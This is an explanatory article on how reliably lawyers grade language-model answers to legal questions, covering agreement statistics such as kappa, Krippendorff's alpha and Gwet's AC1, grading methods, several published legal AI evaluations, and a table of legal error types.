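# Reliability of Expert Human Review of Language-Model Legal Answers: Agreement, Error Types and Sample Sizes

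## What does it mean for a lawyer's review of a machine answer to be reliable?

Researchers usually rely on expert review to find out how often a language model answers legal questions correctly. Legally trained people (practising lawyers, law professors, law librarians and sometimes law students) grade the model's answers, and the researchers publish accuracy and error rates based on the grades. These rates depend on the reviewers as well as the model, since a different panel might have graded the same answers differently. Psychologists, physicians and communications scholars faced this problem decades ago when they asked several people to diagnose a patient, read an X-ray or classify a newspaper article, and legal studies now use statistics from those fields.

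Suppose a user asks a model how long a company has to sue for breach of a written contract in New York. The model answers six years from the breach, under section 213 of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules. One lawyer marks the answer correct because six years is the general rule for contracts. Another marks it wrong because the company may have bought goods, and section 2-725 of the Uniform Commercial Code sets a four-year limit for sales of goods. A client who trusted the answer could therefore wait too long and lose the claim.

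The split shows a lack of reliability, because the grade depends on which lawyer gives it. Which lawyer is right is a question of validity. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, define reliability as the overall consistency of a judgment and tie validity to criteria outside the judgment. In law, the outside criterion is a statute, a decided case or a reference answer that an expert wrote in advance. If the company had in fact bought a machine, and both lawyers, neither of whom handles sales, had marked "six years" correct, they would have agreed perfectly but both been wrong.

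Disagreement between reviewers shows the minimum number of mistakes they have made. If the law has one answer and two reviewers split on whether the model gave it, one of them is wrong, so 20 split answers in 100 mean at least 20 mistaken grades out of 200. Agreement doesn't show the maximum, because reviewers who agree can both be wrong. This is why Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, claims only that unreliable data reduce the chance of reaching valid conclusions, not that reliable data guarantee them.

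Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, treat reproducibility by other people as the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. Their conditions for a fair test apply to legal review with little change. The reviewers must work separately from common instructions, on a roughly random sample of the material, and they must be the kind of people who could be found elsewhere. If only the professor who designed the grading scheme can apply it, the resulting accuracy rate reflects only that professor's opinion of the model.

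Software can mark a multiple-choice examination without these problems, but lawyers mostly ask questions that call for prose. *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm et al., 2026) notes that several differently worded statements of a legal rule may all be valid, while a small change of wording can alter the legal meaning. Automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text, are therefore poorly suited to the task. For example, replacing "six years" with "four years" changes only one word but gives a different deadline. "The claimant must commence the action before the sixth anniversary of the breach" gives the same deadline as the model's answer above, though the two share hardly a word.

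A reviewer also has to look up the authority, and programs can do only part of that work. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used a language model to extract the legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments, together with the citations relevant to each issue. An automatic filter then compared the citations with the text of the judgment. Of 264 citations, experts had classed 31 as hallucinated. The filter removed 29 of these, along with 7 valid ones. The experts rejected about a quarter of the remaining citations as irrelevant to the issue. Most of those did appear in the judgment, so it took a tax lawyer to recognise that they were irrelevant.

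The correct answer can also depend on the state and the date. Illinois allows ten years to sue on most written contracts, while New York allows six. Ohio allowed fifteen until 2012, then eight, and since 2021 has allowed six for new claims. A reviewer who doesn't know which state and year the question concerns cannot grade the answer, and two reviewers who assume different ones will disagree even if both have read the law correctly.

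### Measures of agreement

Researchers measure reliability by double grading, in which two or more reviewers grade the same answers without seeing each other's grades. The simplest summary is percent agreement, the share of answers that received the same grade. Hayes and Krippendorff call this measure flawed in nearly all important respects. Percent agreement falls as the number of available grades rises, and it has no meaningful zero, because two people who grade by tossing a coin will agree about half the time.

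Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for that chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned grades in their usual proportions without regard to the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

In a hypothetical example, two lawyers review two batches of 100 answers and agree on 80 in each. The table gives the counts and two further coefficients, which the following paragraphs define.

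| | Skewed batch | Even batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both lawyers grade "correct" | 70 | 40 |
| Both grade "wrong" | 10 | 40 |
| Only lawyer A grades "correct" | 10 | 10 |
| Only lawyer B grades "correct" | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

In the skewed batch, each lawyer grades 80 answers correct and 20 wrong. By chance they would both grade "correct" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time and both grade "wrong" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.68 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. In the even batch, each lawyer grades half the answers correct, so pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

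The gap reflects a real difference in how often the lawyers agree that an answer is wrong. When lawyer A marks an answer wrong, B agrees 40 times out of 50 in the even batch but only 10 times out of 20 in the skewed batch. Both lawyers would report a 20 percent error rate for the skewed batch, so their matching rates would hide this disagreement. The model's error rate there is 10 percent if both lawyers must mark an answer wrong for it to count, and 30 percent if one is enough. Most of the 80 percent agreement comes from answers that both lawyers passed, so it provides little evidence of whether they can find the bad ones.

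Many studies grade answers on a scale, say from 1 to 5, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa uses the same formula as unweighted kappa but gives partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference counts as a quarter of full disagreement with linear weights and a sixteenth with quadratic weights. With quadratic weights, two lawyers who differed by one point on every answer would therefore still have a weighted observed agreement of 94 percent.

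Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead: α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from everyone's pooled grades. In the skewed batch, the pool holds 160 grades of "correct" and 40 of "wrong", and two grades drawn from it at random differ 32 percent of the time. The lawyers differed 20 percent of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.38. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) covers cases with any number of observers, missing data, and several kinds of scale. Handling missing data matters in legal work because busy reviewers seldom all grade every answer. The choice of scale also affects alpha. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated 40 newspaper articles from 0 to 3, and alpha was 0.48 when the ratings were treated as unordered labels and 0.76 when they were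 treated as ranks.

For two reviewers and two grades, alpha and kappa are usually close, but they differ when one reviewer is stricter than the other. Suppose that all 20 disagreements in the skewed batch were answers that A passed and B failed. This systematic difference in standards is not an improvement, yet kappa rises from 0.375 to 0.41 because the two lawyers' pass rates now differ, which lowers chance agreement. Alpha stays at 0.38. Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa as a measure of reliability partly for this reason.

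Statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance agreement. For two grades, that term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the reviewers grade "correct". For more than two grades, it is the sum of q(1 − q) over all grades, using each grade's own average share as q, divided by the number of grades minus one. In the skewed batch, chance agreement is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so AC1 is 0.48 / 0.68, or about 0.71. AC2 is the weighted version for ordered scores.

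AC1 is based on the idea that reviewers guess only when they are unsure of an answer, and that most agreement on easy answers is therefore real and should not be discounted as luck. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) reports a case in which kappa seems absurdly low. Two clinicians assessed eight patients for a personality disorder. They agreed that seven did not have it, and only one of them diagnosed it in the eighth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.86.

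AC1 can mislead in the opposite direction. If two reviewers each mark 90 percent of answers "correct" at random, without reading them, they will agree 82 percent of the time. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.78. Geijer and colleagues note that when two reviewers give each grade at the same rate as each other, AC1 uses the expected rate of disagreement where kappa uses the expected rate of agreement, so more skew raises AC1 and lowers kappa. A high AC1 on lopsided grades therefore can't distinguish careful reviewers grading mostly good answers from reviewers who pass nearly everything. Krippendorff, who developed alpha, co-wrote the paper that recommends it as the standard, and Gwet, who developed AC1, co-wrote the paper that recommends it over kappa.

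### Skewed grades in two legal studies

In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) plotted kappa against the share of items in the more common category and found that the distortion became evident once that share passed about 60 percent. The share is far higher in two legal studies from 2026.

Xu and colleagues took 50 paragraphs from ten decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union and had two open models each turn every paragraph into a short statement of the legal rule. A final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law then graded the 100 statements against a written list of criteria. They checked whether each statement had the three parts required for validity, scored its quality from 1 to 3 on several dimensions, and gave an overall score. Nearly all the statements passed. Xu and colleagues report five "invalid" labels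 in 200 at one point and five invalid statements in 100 at another, and the mean score for fidelity to the source was 2.95 out of 3. Because of this skew, they preferred AC1 to kappa as the measure of agreement. They report a value of 0.96 (0.94 in a later comparison), which they take as validation of their guidelines.

That seems too generous, at least for the label "valid". Two reviewers who assigned this label at random to 95 to 97.5 percent of the statements would reach an AC1 of roughly 0.90 to 0.95. The graders also disagreed noticeably about whether a statement expressed a norm and not merely a fact, which was the only requirement that any statement failed.

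The experts' overall scores are better evidence of careful reading. They averaged 2.66 for statements from well-established cases and 2.35 for statements from recent ones, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). GPT-OSS, one of the models that Xu and colleagues also tested as a grader, reached an AC1 of 0.91 with one expert and 0.93 with the other, but its scores did not differ significantly between old and new cases. A grader can evidently reach an AC1 above 0.9 with human experts and still miss a difference that appears in their grades.

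In a study by Piccioli and colleagues, two tax lawyers with doctorates practised on 20 judgments and settled their guidelines, then separately graded the model's work on 20 new ones, which yielded 28 issues for comparison. They scored nine aspects from 1 to 5, and most scores were 4 or 5. Agreement, measured by AC2 with quadratic weights, was lowest, at 0.93, on whether the model had framed the issue at the right level of generality. On that aspect, the two experts gave the same score only 64.3 percent of the time, and weighted kappa, with the same quadratic weights, was 0.48.

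Scores for the form of the summaries produced the strangest pair of statistics, an AC2 of 0.98 and a kappa of −0.11, which is worse than chance. The two experts gave identical scores 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than a point. Piccioli and colleagues call kappa "unstable and not informative on its own" when scores cluster like this. These figures and the published averages imply that one expert gave 24 fives and 4 fours, the other gave 26 fives and 2 fours, and they never gave a four to the same summary.

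Six one-point differences are no reason to call these two experts unreliable. But the agreement figure of 0.98 does not prove that they would both recognise a badly written summary, because neither scored one below 4. Both gave the model's statement of the case's outcome a 5 on all 28 issues, which makes AC2 exactly 1.00 and leaves kappa undefined, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. The grades did vary in the count of citations whose purpose the model had explained faithfully. There, weighted kappa was 0.85 or 0.91, depending on the weights, and the coefficients no longer diverged.

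The graders in both studies had the source text to work from. A reviewer of the New York answer has to find the law first, which gives reviewers more room to disagree.

### Verbal bands and thresholds

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word. The most common scheme comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who in 1977 labelled kappas up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Wongpakaran and colleagues compare it with Fleiss's scheme, which labels values below 0.40 "poor" and those above 0.75 "excellent". The skewed batch's kappa of 0.375 is therefore "fair" under the first scheme and "poor" under the second. Its AC1 of 0.71 would be "substantial" under Landis and Koch, but Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply those labels to AC1.

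Krippendorff is stricter. He usually advises relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.800 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.800. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a help page for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, lists 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900 as the minimum acceptable alphas a user can choose. Both batches in the example fall below 0.667.

All these cut-offs are conventions. Landis and Koch acknowledged that theirs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that researchers should ask whether the remaining unreliability is tolerable for their intended use, not whether agreement beats chance. Grades good enough to separate a model that is right 90 percent of the time from one that is right 50 percent of the time may be useless for ranking two models a couple of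 points apart. A coefficient from 28 issues is also a rough estimate.

The choice of coefficient can matter more than the choice of band. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared relevance grades from GPT-4o with human grades in a legal search system. The same grades gave 56 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.35, an alpha of 0.70 and a quadratically weighted AC2 of 0.78. Much of that spread comes from partial credit, which the unweighted kappa does not give, and a reader who saw only one of the figures could not guess the others. Geijer and colleagues recommend reporting at least two measures and comparing kappas between studies only in broad terms. When two reviewers grade answers as correct or wrong, printing the four counts is better still, because readers can then compute any coefficient they trust and see how many of the errors both reviewers found.

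## How do lawyers and legal scholars grade a machine's answer, and does the method matter?

Reviewers grade legal answers in four main ways. Some look up the law and give the answer a label such as "correct". Others score it against a reference answer, award points from a rubric, or choose the better of two answers. The same answer can pass under one method and lose marks under another. One example is the New York answer, which gave six years under section 213 but left out the four-year limit for sales of goods.

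### One answer under four methods

Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, graded answers from commercial legal research tools in two steps. Reviewers first labeled each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, but a true answer that only partly addressed the question still counted as correct. Reviewers then checked the citations in the correct answers. An answer was grounded if its key statements cited relevant authorities, ungrounded if they cited nothing, and misgrounded if the cited source did not support them or did not apply. A lawyer who considers the New York answer true but incomplete would therefore label it correct and grounded, the best possible result. If the answer had cited section 214, which sets a three-year limit for injury claims, it would have been misgrounded and counted as a hallucination.

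Scoring against a reference answer spares the reviewer most of the legal research. If an expert has already written that the limit is six years, or four if the contract is for goods, the reviewer only has to decide how much it matters that the New York answer omits the four-year limit. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a study of legal research tools by a company that tests AI products, a correct answer earned 2 points out of 3 for accuracy if its omissions left it reliable as a whole, and 1 point if they cast doubt on it. Two careful lawyers could easily disagree about whether the New York answer should get 1 point or 2.

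A point rubric lists what the answer to one question should contain. For the New York question, it might give 2 points for the six-year limit, 1 for section 213, 1 for saying that time runs from the breach and 2 for the four-year limit on goods. It might also deduct 2 for an invented authority. The answer would score 4 out of 6 because it omits the limit on goods. Reviewers don't have to decide how much that omission matters, because the author of the rubric has already done so. But if the author forgot about sales of goods, every reviewer would give the answer full marks.

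In a pairwise comparison, the New York answer might beat one that gives only the four-year limit and lose to one that gives both limits. Neither result shows whether a client could safely rely on the New York answer.

The methods also treat long answers differently. When a single false statement makes an answer incorrect, each extra sentence is another chance to fail. In spring 2024 tests by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated in a third of its answers, the highest rate among the three legal tools. It also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which the researchers give as one reason for its errors. When graders use a reference answer or a rubric, a longer answer has more chances to mention the points that earn credit.

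### A grading protocol, step by step

A careful study begins with a written guide that defines every label or score. After three reviewers had graded the answers, Magesh and colleagues tested their guide by having a fourth regrade a random sample of 48 using only the written criteria. The fourth reviewer had not discussed the work with the others or seen their labels. The researchers also registered their questions publicly before running them, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

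The reviewers should then try the guide on a pilot batch, discuss where they differed and revise the wording. They should leave the pilot answers out of the final results, because reviewers who have discussed an answer can no longer grade it independently. The two tax lawyers in the Italian study did this.

Next, the organisers hide who wrote each answer. Vals AI removed identifying details, such as links to a product's own database, but kept links to public sources so that reviewers could check them. A reviewer could probably still have guessed which answers came from people, because the lawyers in the Vals study tended to write shorter and more direct answers than the AI products did.

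Source checking takes up much of a reviewer's time. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review an answer about a contract. One compares each sentence of the answer with the relevant clause. Another opens every citation, then searches the whole contract for key words to find anything the answer missed, which checking citations alone would not reveal. Questions about the law in general have no single document to search, so a reviewer without a reference answer has to know or find out which exceptions exist.

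Two reviewers then separately grade every answer, or at least a random sample. The organisers should calculate agreement from these first grades, because agreement reached after discussion is little evidence of how consistently reviewers grade on their own.

Adjudication is the last step, and Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *There is no free benchmark* that studies often need several trained reviewers to resolve disagreements. They also recommend using more reviewers where quality is a matter of opinion, as with the persuasiveness of a brief, so that individual preferences average out. In such cases, the average is a reasonable summary of the reviewers' views. But if two reviewers disagree about whether the four-year limit applies to a contract, a third should look it up, because averaging a right grade with a wrong one gives a partly wrong grade.

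### The Vals legal research study

Vals AI followed much of this protocol in its October 2025 study. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions about US law, along with reference answers and the sources they expected. Vals AI put the questions to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. It also gave the same questions to lawyers from a US firm, who had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

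Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. At least two graded every answer, and each scored all the answers to the questions assigned to them. This last rule is a real strength, because a strict reviewer then lowers every competitor's score on a question, not just one's. The reviewers used this scale, shown here in shortened form:

| Points | Accuracy (50% of the total) | Authoritativeness (40%) | Appropriateness (10%) |
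|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct; any omissions are minor and not misleading | Includes the citations in the reference answer | Not used |
| 2 | Correct, with errors or omissions that leave it reliable as a whole | Relevant and valid citations, but weaker ones | Clear and ready to share |
| 1 | Correct, but with errors or omissions that cast doubt on the whole | Some of the expected citations, with others wrong or missing | Too short, too long, or in need of at least 15 minutes' correction |
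| 0 | Incorrect, or no response | No citations, or none that support the answer | Unusable, or no response |

Vals AI averaged the reviewers' scores for each criterion, sent zeros to a third reviewer for verification, and then applied the weights. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. Vals AI dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction, an error that the lawyers and three of the four AI products had identified.

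A single point can change an answer's score substantially. Suppose the New York answer earns 2 points for its authorities and 2 for its presentation. If each score counts as a share of its maximum, a lawyer who awards 2 for accuracy gives the answer 70 percent, while one who awards 1 gives it 53 percent. Random differences like this largely cancel out over 200 questions, but the products were at most four points apart, and 200 questions may be too few to establish a gap that small.

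Different weights would not have changed first or last place, because Counsel Stack scored highest on all three criteria and the lawyers scored lowest on all three. ChatGPT's position depends more on the weights. Its accuracy of 80 percent equalled the average for the legal products, so a user who cares only about whether the answer is right would see almost no difference between them. But its score for authoritativeness was 6 points below their average, which lowers its total by about 2.4 points.

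Vals AI did not report percent agreement, kappa or any other measure of agreement between its reviewers, although every answer had at least two grades from which to calculate one. Averaging the grades hides disagreements, because scores of 3 and 1 have the same average as two scores of 2. One of the worked examples in the appendix suggests that the scoring guide left room for disagreement. ChatGPT did not attempt a question about campaign contribution limits and referred the user to official sources, but the reviewers gave it half a point on average, "for unknown reasons" according to Vals AI.

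The third reviewer was only a partial safeguard. Checking zeros can raise a score that is too low, but a wrong answer that both reviewers accepted would keep its marks. The AI products received more zeros than the lawyers, so the check had more chances to raise the products' scores.

Using reference answers probably also affected the gap between the lawyers and the products. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. The reference answer said that it generally does not, then gave several exceptions. The products covered the exceptions and scored between 80 and 100 percent. The lawyers discussed the statutory definition and one non-authoritative court ruling, and scored 18 percent. Vals AI believes that the lawyers lost marks across the study because their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answers.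 Under Magesh and colleagues' labels, leaving out the exceptions would not by itself have made an answer incorrect.

A reference answer can also go out of date. The firms' answer to a question about hospital financial assistance listed three states with laws requiring uniform application forms as of March 2025. One of them, Colorado, repealed its law effective July 1, and Vals AI collected the responses in the first three weeks of July. ChatGPT listed only the other two states. A reviewer who followed the reference answer closely could have marked Colorado as an omission, while one who checked the date could have given ChatGPT credit for leaving it out. Vals AI let reviewers depart from a reference answer that was incomplete or had minor errors, which is sensible but gives them another reason to disagree.

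### The "Vibe Evaluation" critique

The October study followed Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025, which compared four legal AI tools with lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and marking up contracts. Vals AI's automatic platform graded the responses against model answers, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). The legal services company Cognia helped with human review, according to Legal IT Insider's *vLex and Vecflow give their key takeaways on Vals AI GenAI benchmarking*.

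Many commentators concluded from Vals AI's February report that AI was now better than lawyers. *Vibe Evaluation*, a white paper from Elevate, a company that sells legal services and technology, challenges that conclusion. Elevate's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2025), a preview by one of the paper's two authors, argues that Vals AI left out details of its method that could change how readers interpret the results. It also questions whether readers can apply the findings to their own work. The preview acknowledges that the report claimed only to be a "vibe check" on the quality of legal AI, so part of the complaint is about the headlines rather than the report.

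Elevate released *Debunking the Myth* (2025) on October 27, 2025, about two weeks after the legal research study came out. According to the paper, its authors were already preparing to publish when the study appeared, so it is not a response. The complaint about missing detail applies much less to the study, because Vals AI published its full scoring guide, sample questions and a list of limitations. The complaint still applies to the reviewers, because Vals AI named five of them but did not say how many there were, how often they disagreed or how many zeros the third reviewer changed.

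These results may not carry over to a reader's own work. Vals AI asked each question in a single prompt, told the products which jurisdiction to search and allowed no follow-up questions. The lawyers came from one firm, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* notes that they apparently had no supervising partner sending weak answers back, as they might have had in practice. The score of 69 percent therefore reflects one group's answers under these conditions and does not establish what lawyers in general can do.

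LawSites' *At Law Librarians Annual Meeting Panel Tackles the Challenge of Benchmarking AI* (2025) reports related complaints that the study by Magesh and colleagues used a Thomson Reuters product, Practical Law, for tasks outside its purpose. Vals AI avoids this problem by testing products only with their makers' consent and on tasks the products were designed for. The drawback is that makers can withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer reports that at least one major company did.

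Vals AI does not appear to have responded publicly to *Vibe Evaluation*. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked with Vals AI, did discuss the October study's limits with Artificial Lawyer. She agreed that accuracy is only part of a product's value, but said that qualities that depend on the user are very hard to assess at scale. She also pointed out that the study did not test research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble.

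### Rubrics against pairwise comparisons

Researchers can't easily tell which grading method is better, because each has its own definition of quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by producing documents that they had ranked by quality in advance. They took 30 tasks from a private collection held by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks reflect work at large law firms, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour or preparing questions for a first interview with a defendant.

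Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote documents for every task at three levels of quality. The prompts differed only in whether they asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level so that the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad draft.

The reviewers were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each of the three levels. The lawyers alternated between tasks where they scored the documents with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task and tasks where they compared the documents in pairs. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

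| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the intended document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks on which the pooled grades put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is calculated by pooling all the lawyers' grades on a task and ranking the three levels. It is 1 if the ranking matches the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels have swapped places, and −1 if the order is reversed. The win rate in the second row treats each judgment separately and counts a tied rubric score as half a win.

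Pairwise comparison does better on both measures, but its advantage for a single judgment is much smaller than the rank correlations suggest. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently had a 67 percent chance of choosing the intended document, a majority would choose it about 93 percent of the time. Pooling can therefore turn fairly weak individual judgments into an almost perfect ranking. A study with two reviewers would not get this benefit, and the advantage would probably be closer to the difference between 67 and 54 percent.

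Even after averaging, the rubric scores put the levels in the right order only slightly more often than chance, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on single criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the five rubrics they examined closely, most criteria concerned completeness, and a criterion based on whether a document mentions a point can't distinguish between two documents that both mention it. Removing the deductions for errors made little difference to the lawyers' rankings.

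#### How far the lawyers agreed

The agreement figures are weaker than the headline results. With the rubrics, two or more lawyers scored the same document only 206 times, and their agreement was 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. Pairwise comparison had only three such overlaps because lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, so Yang and colleagues checked whether lawyers preferred the same quality level on the same task. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2 percent of the time, and any two lawyers matched 55.3 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from how many comparisons each level won, was 0.133.

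These pairwise figures are not directly comparable with the 0.442 for rubrics because they concern different documents. They show, however, that the lawyers had little in common beyond a general preference for the higher level. Two people who each independently chose the intended document 66.9 percent of the time would agree 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7 percent of the time, which is almost exactly how often the lawyers agreed. The ranking is reliable because many people voted, so its reliability does not mean that any one voter's judgment is reliable.

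#### Quality or length?

The intended order might not be a true order of quality, because documents were labelled "excellent" when a model had been told to write excellent work. Yang and colleagues had some evidence that the instruction made a difference. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the variation realistic, and GPT-5.4 chose "excellent" over "good" documents 69 times out of 100. But the prompts raised or lowered all six dimensions together, whereas a real memo might be thorough but badly reasoned. When Yang and colleagues mixed the dimensions, the advantage of pairwise comparison persisted, but only GPT-5.4 graded those documents.

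The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs, and "excellent" documents were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones. A lawyer who always chose the longer document would therefore have chosen the higher-level one almost every time. To test whether length affected the lawyers' choices, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of them to repeat 300 comparisons after the model had rewritten the weaker document to be longer than the "excellent" one. The share of choices for the "excellent" document fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent, so the lawyers now more often preferred the document that was supposed to be worse.

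Yang and colleagues split the original preference into two parts with a simple model. They assumed that being longer helps the "excellent" document as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 50% + Q + L  
after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two-thirds of the advantage above chance was associated with length. If length were balanced, the "excellent" document would win 57 percent of the time. That is close to the 54.2 percent for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of documents, and length may also have raised the rubric scores.

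This does not necessarily mean the lawyers were biased, since a longer memo may cover more exceptions and the rewriting may have improved the weaker documents in other ways. The size of the original length gap also made no clear difference to the lawyers' choices. But they took a median of under two minutes, which left little time to check sources, and Yang and colleagues accept that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

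The results by experience also cast doubt on whether the levels represented real legal quality. Lawyers with seven years' experience or less chose the intended document about 74 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those with 20 years or more. If the levels did represent quality, the most senior lawyers should have been at least as good at recognising it. The groups are small, with only seven lawyers in the most senior one, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers look for something the prompts did not control, or that they dislike long memos.

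The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that many lawyers, comparing documents in pairs, can detect a difference in style, depth and length that these rubrics largely missed. It does not establish that the lawyers were better at recognising good legal work, because three versions with the same substance may have deserved roughly equal scores.

A ranking also doesn't show how often answers are wrong. Lawyers can correctly rank three answers that all miss the four-year limit for goods, but even the top-ranked answer will mislead a client who sold a machine. A ranking may be enough for someone choosing between two drafting tools, but measuring how often a tool gives wrong advice requires reviewers to check each answer against the law or a reference answer. Yang and colleagues credit rubrics with recording why one document scored higher than another and letting others audit the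 grades. They suggest that lawyers might use a rubric as a guide while comparing documents, which could combine some benefits of both methods.

### Splitting an answer into single points

Reviewers may also disagree because they weigh the several claims in an answer differently. Enguehard and colleagues, at the contract software company Robin AI and at Amazon Web Services, tried to reduce this problem by having a language model split each answer into self-contained pieces of information, which they call legal data points. A reviewer then tags each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that is missing.

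The tags produce two scores. Correctness is the number of correct points divided by the number of correct and incorrect points. Relevance combines two fractions: precision, which falls when an answer includes irrelevant points, and recall, which falls when it omits important ones. The score is their harmonic mean:

relevance = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The New York answer might split into three points: the limit is six years, time runs from the breach, and section 213 applies. If a reviewer tags all three as correct and adds the four-year limit for goods as missing, correctness and precision are both 1, recall is 3/4, and relevance is 0.86. If the model combines the first two points into one, recall drops to 2/3 and relevance to 0.80, though the answer has not changed. Two reviewers who work from the same split avoid this source of disagreement.

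Enguehard and colleagues tested grading by tagging points on 150 questions and answers about 12 contracts. Two legal experts graded the answers on a five-point scale, and experts also graded them by tagging the points. Agreement on correctness was 0.77 with the scale and 0.88 with tagging, while agreement on relevance was nearly the same, at 0.53 and 0.54.

Enguehard and colleagues describe the first change as an improvement of 11 percent, but it is a rise of 11 percentage points in raw agreement, with no correction for chance. The results for each type of contract imply that the experts agreed on the correctness of 115 answers with the five-point scale and 132 with the tags, and on the relevance of 80 answers with the scale and 81 with the tags. For distributor agreements, however, they agreed on the correctness of all 17 answers with the scale and only 14 with the tags.

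Part of the gain in agreement may come from how the scores are calculated. On a five-point scale, two experts who find no error can still disagree because one gives a 4 and the other a 5. With tags, if neither expert finds an error, both correctness scores are 1. Most of the answers were correct, so this could happen often. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that both experts would notice a mistake.

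The method also moves some disagreements from the correctness score to the relevance score. The two lawyers who split over the New York answer differed only over whether the omission made it wrong. Under this method, a missing point does not affect correctness, so both lawyers could give the answer a perfect correctness score and still disagree about the omission when scoring relevance. The experts agreed on relevance for only about half the answers.

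## What kinds of error do reviewers distinguish?

A grade of "wrong" does not show whether the model invented a case, took a real one to say the opposite of what it says, or missed an exception. Lawyers need to distinguish these mistakes to catch them, because each calls for a different check. Searching for a case by name will expose an invented one, but not an omitted exception such as a four-year limit.

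The table below combines error types from several published grading schemes. Most examples concern the time limit for suing over a written contract in New York, which is generally six years.

| Error class | Example | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | The model gives three years, New York's limit for injury claims | Read the statute that governs this type of claim |
| Wrong jurisdiction | The model gives ten years, the limit in Illinois | Compare the place in the question with the place each cited law comes from |
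| Overruled or outdated law | The model gives eight years for an Ohio claim that arose in 2024, although Ohio cut the limit to six in 2021 | Check the dates of the statute, and look up each case in a citator, a database of how later courts treated it |
| Misread holding | The model reports that a court refused to enforce an agreement that it in fact upheld | Read the court's own decision, not just the facts or the parties' arguments |
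| Invented authority | The model cites a New York decision that no court issued | Look up every citation and quotation |
| Real authority that does not support the claim (misgrounded answer) | The model cites section 214, on injury claims, for the six-year limit | Read the cited passage next to the claim |
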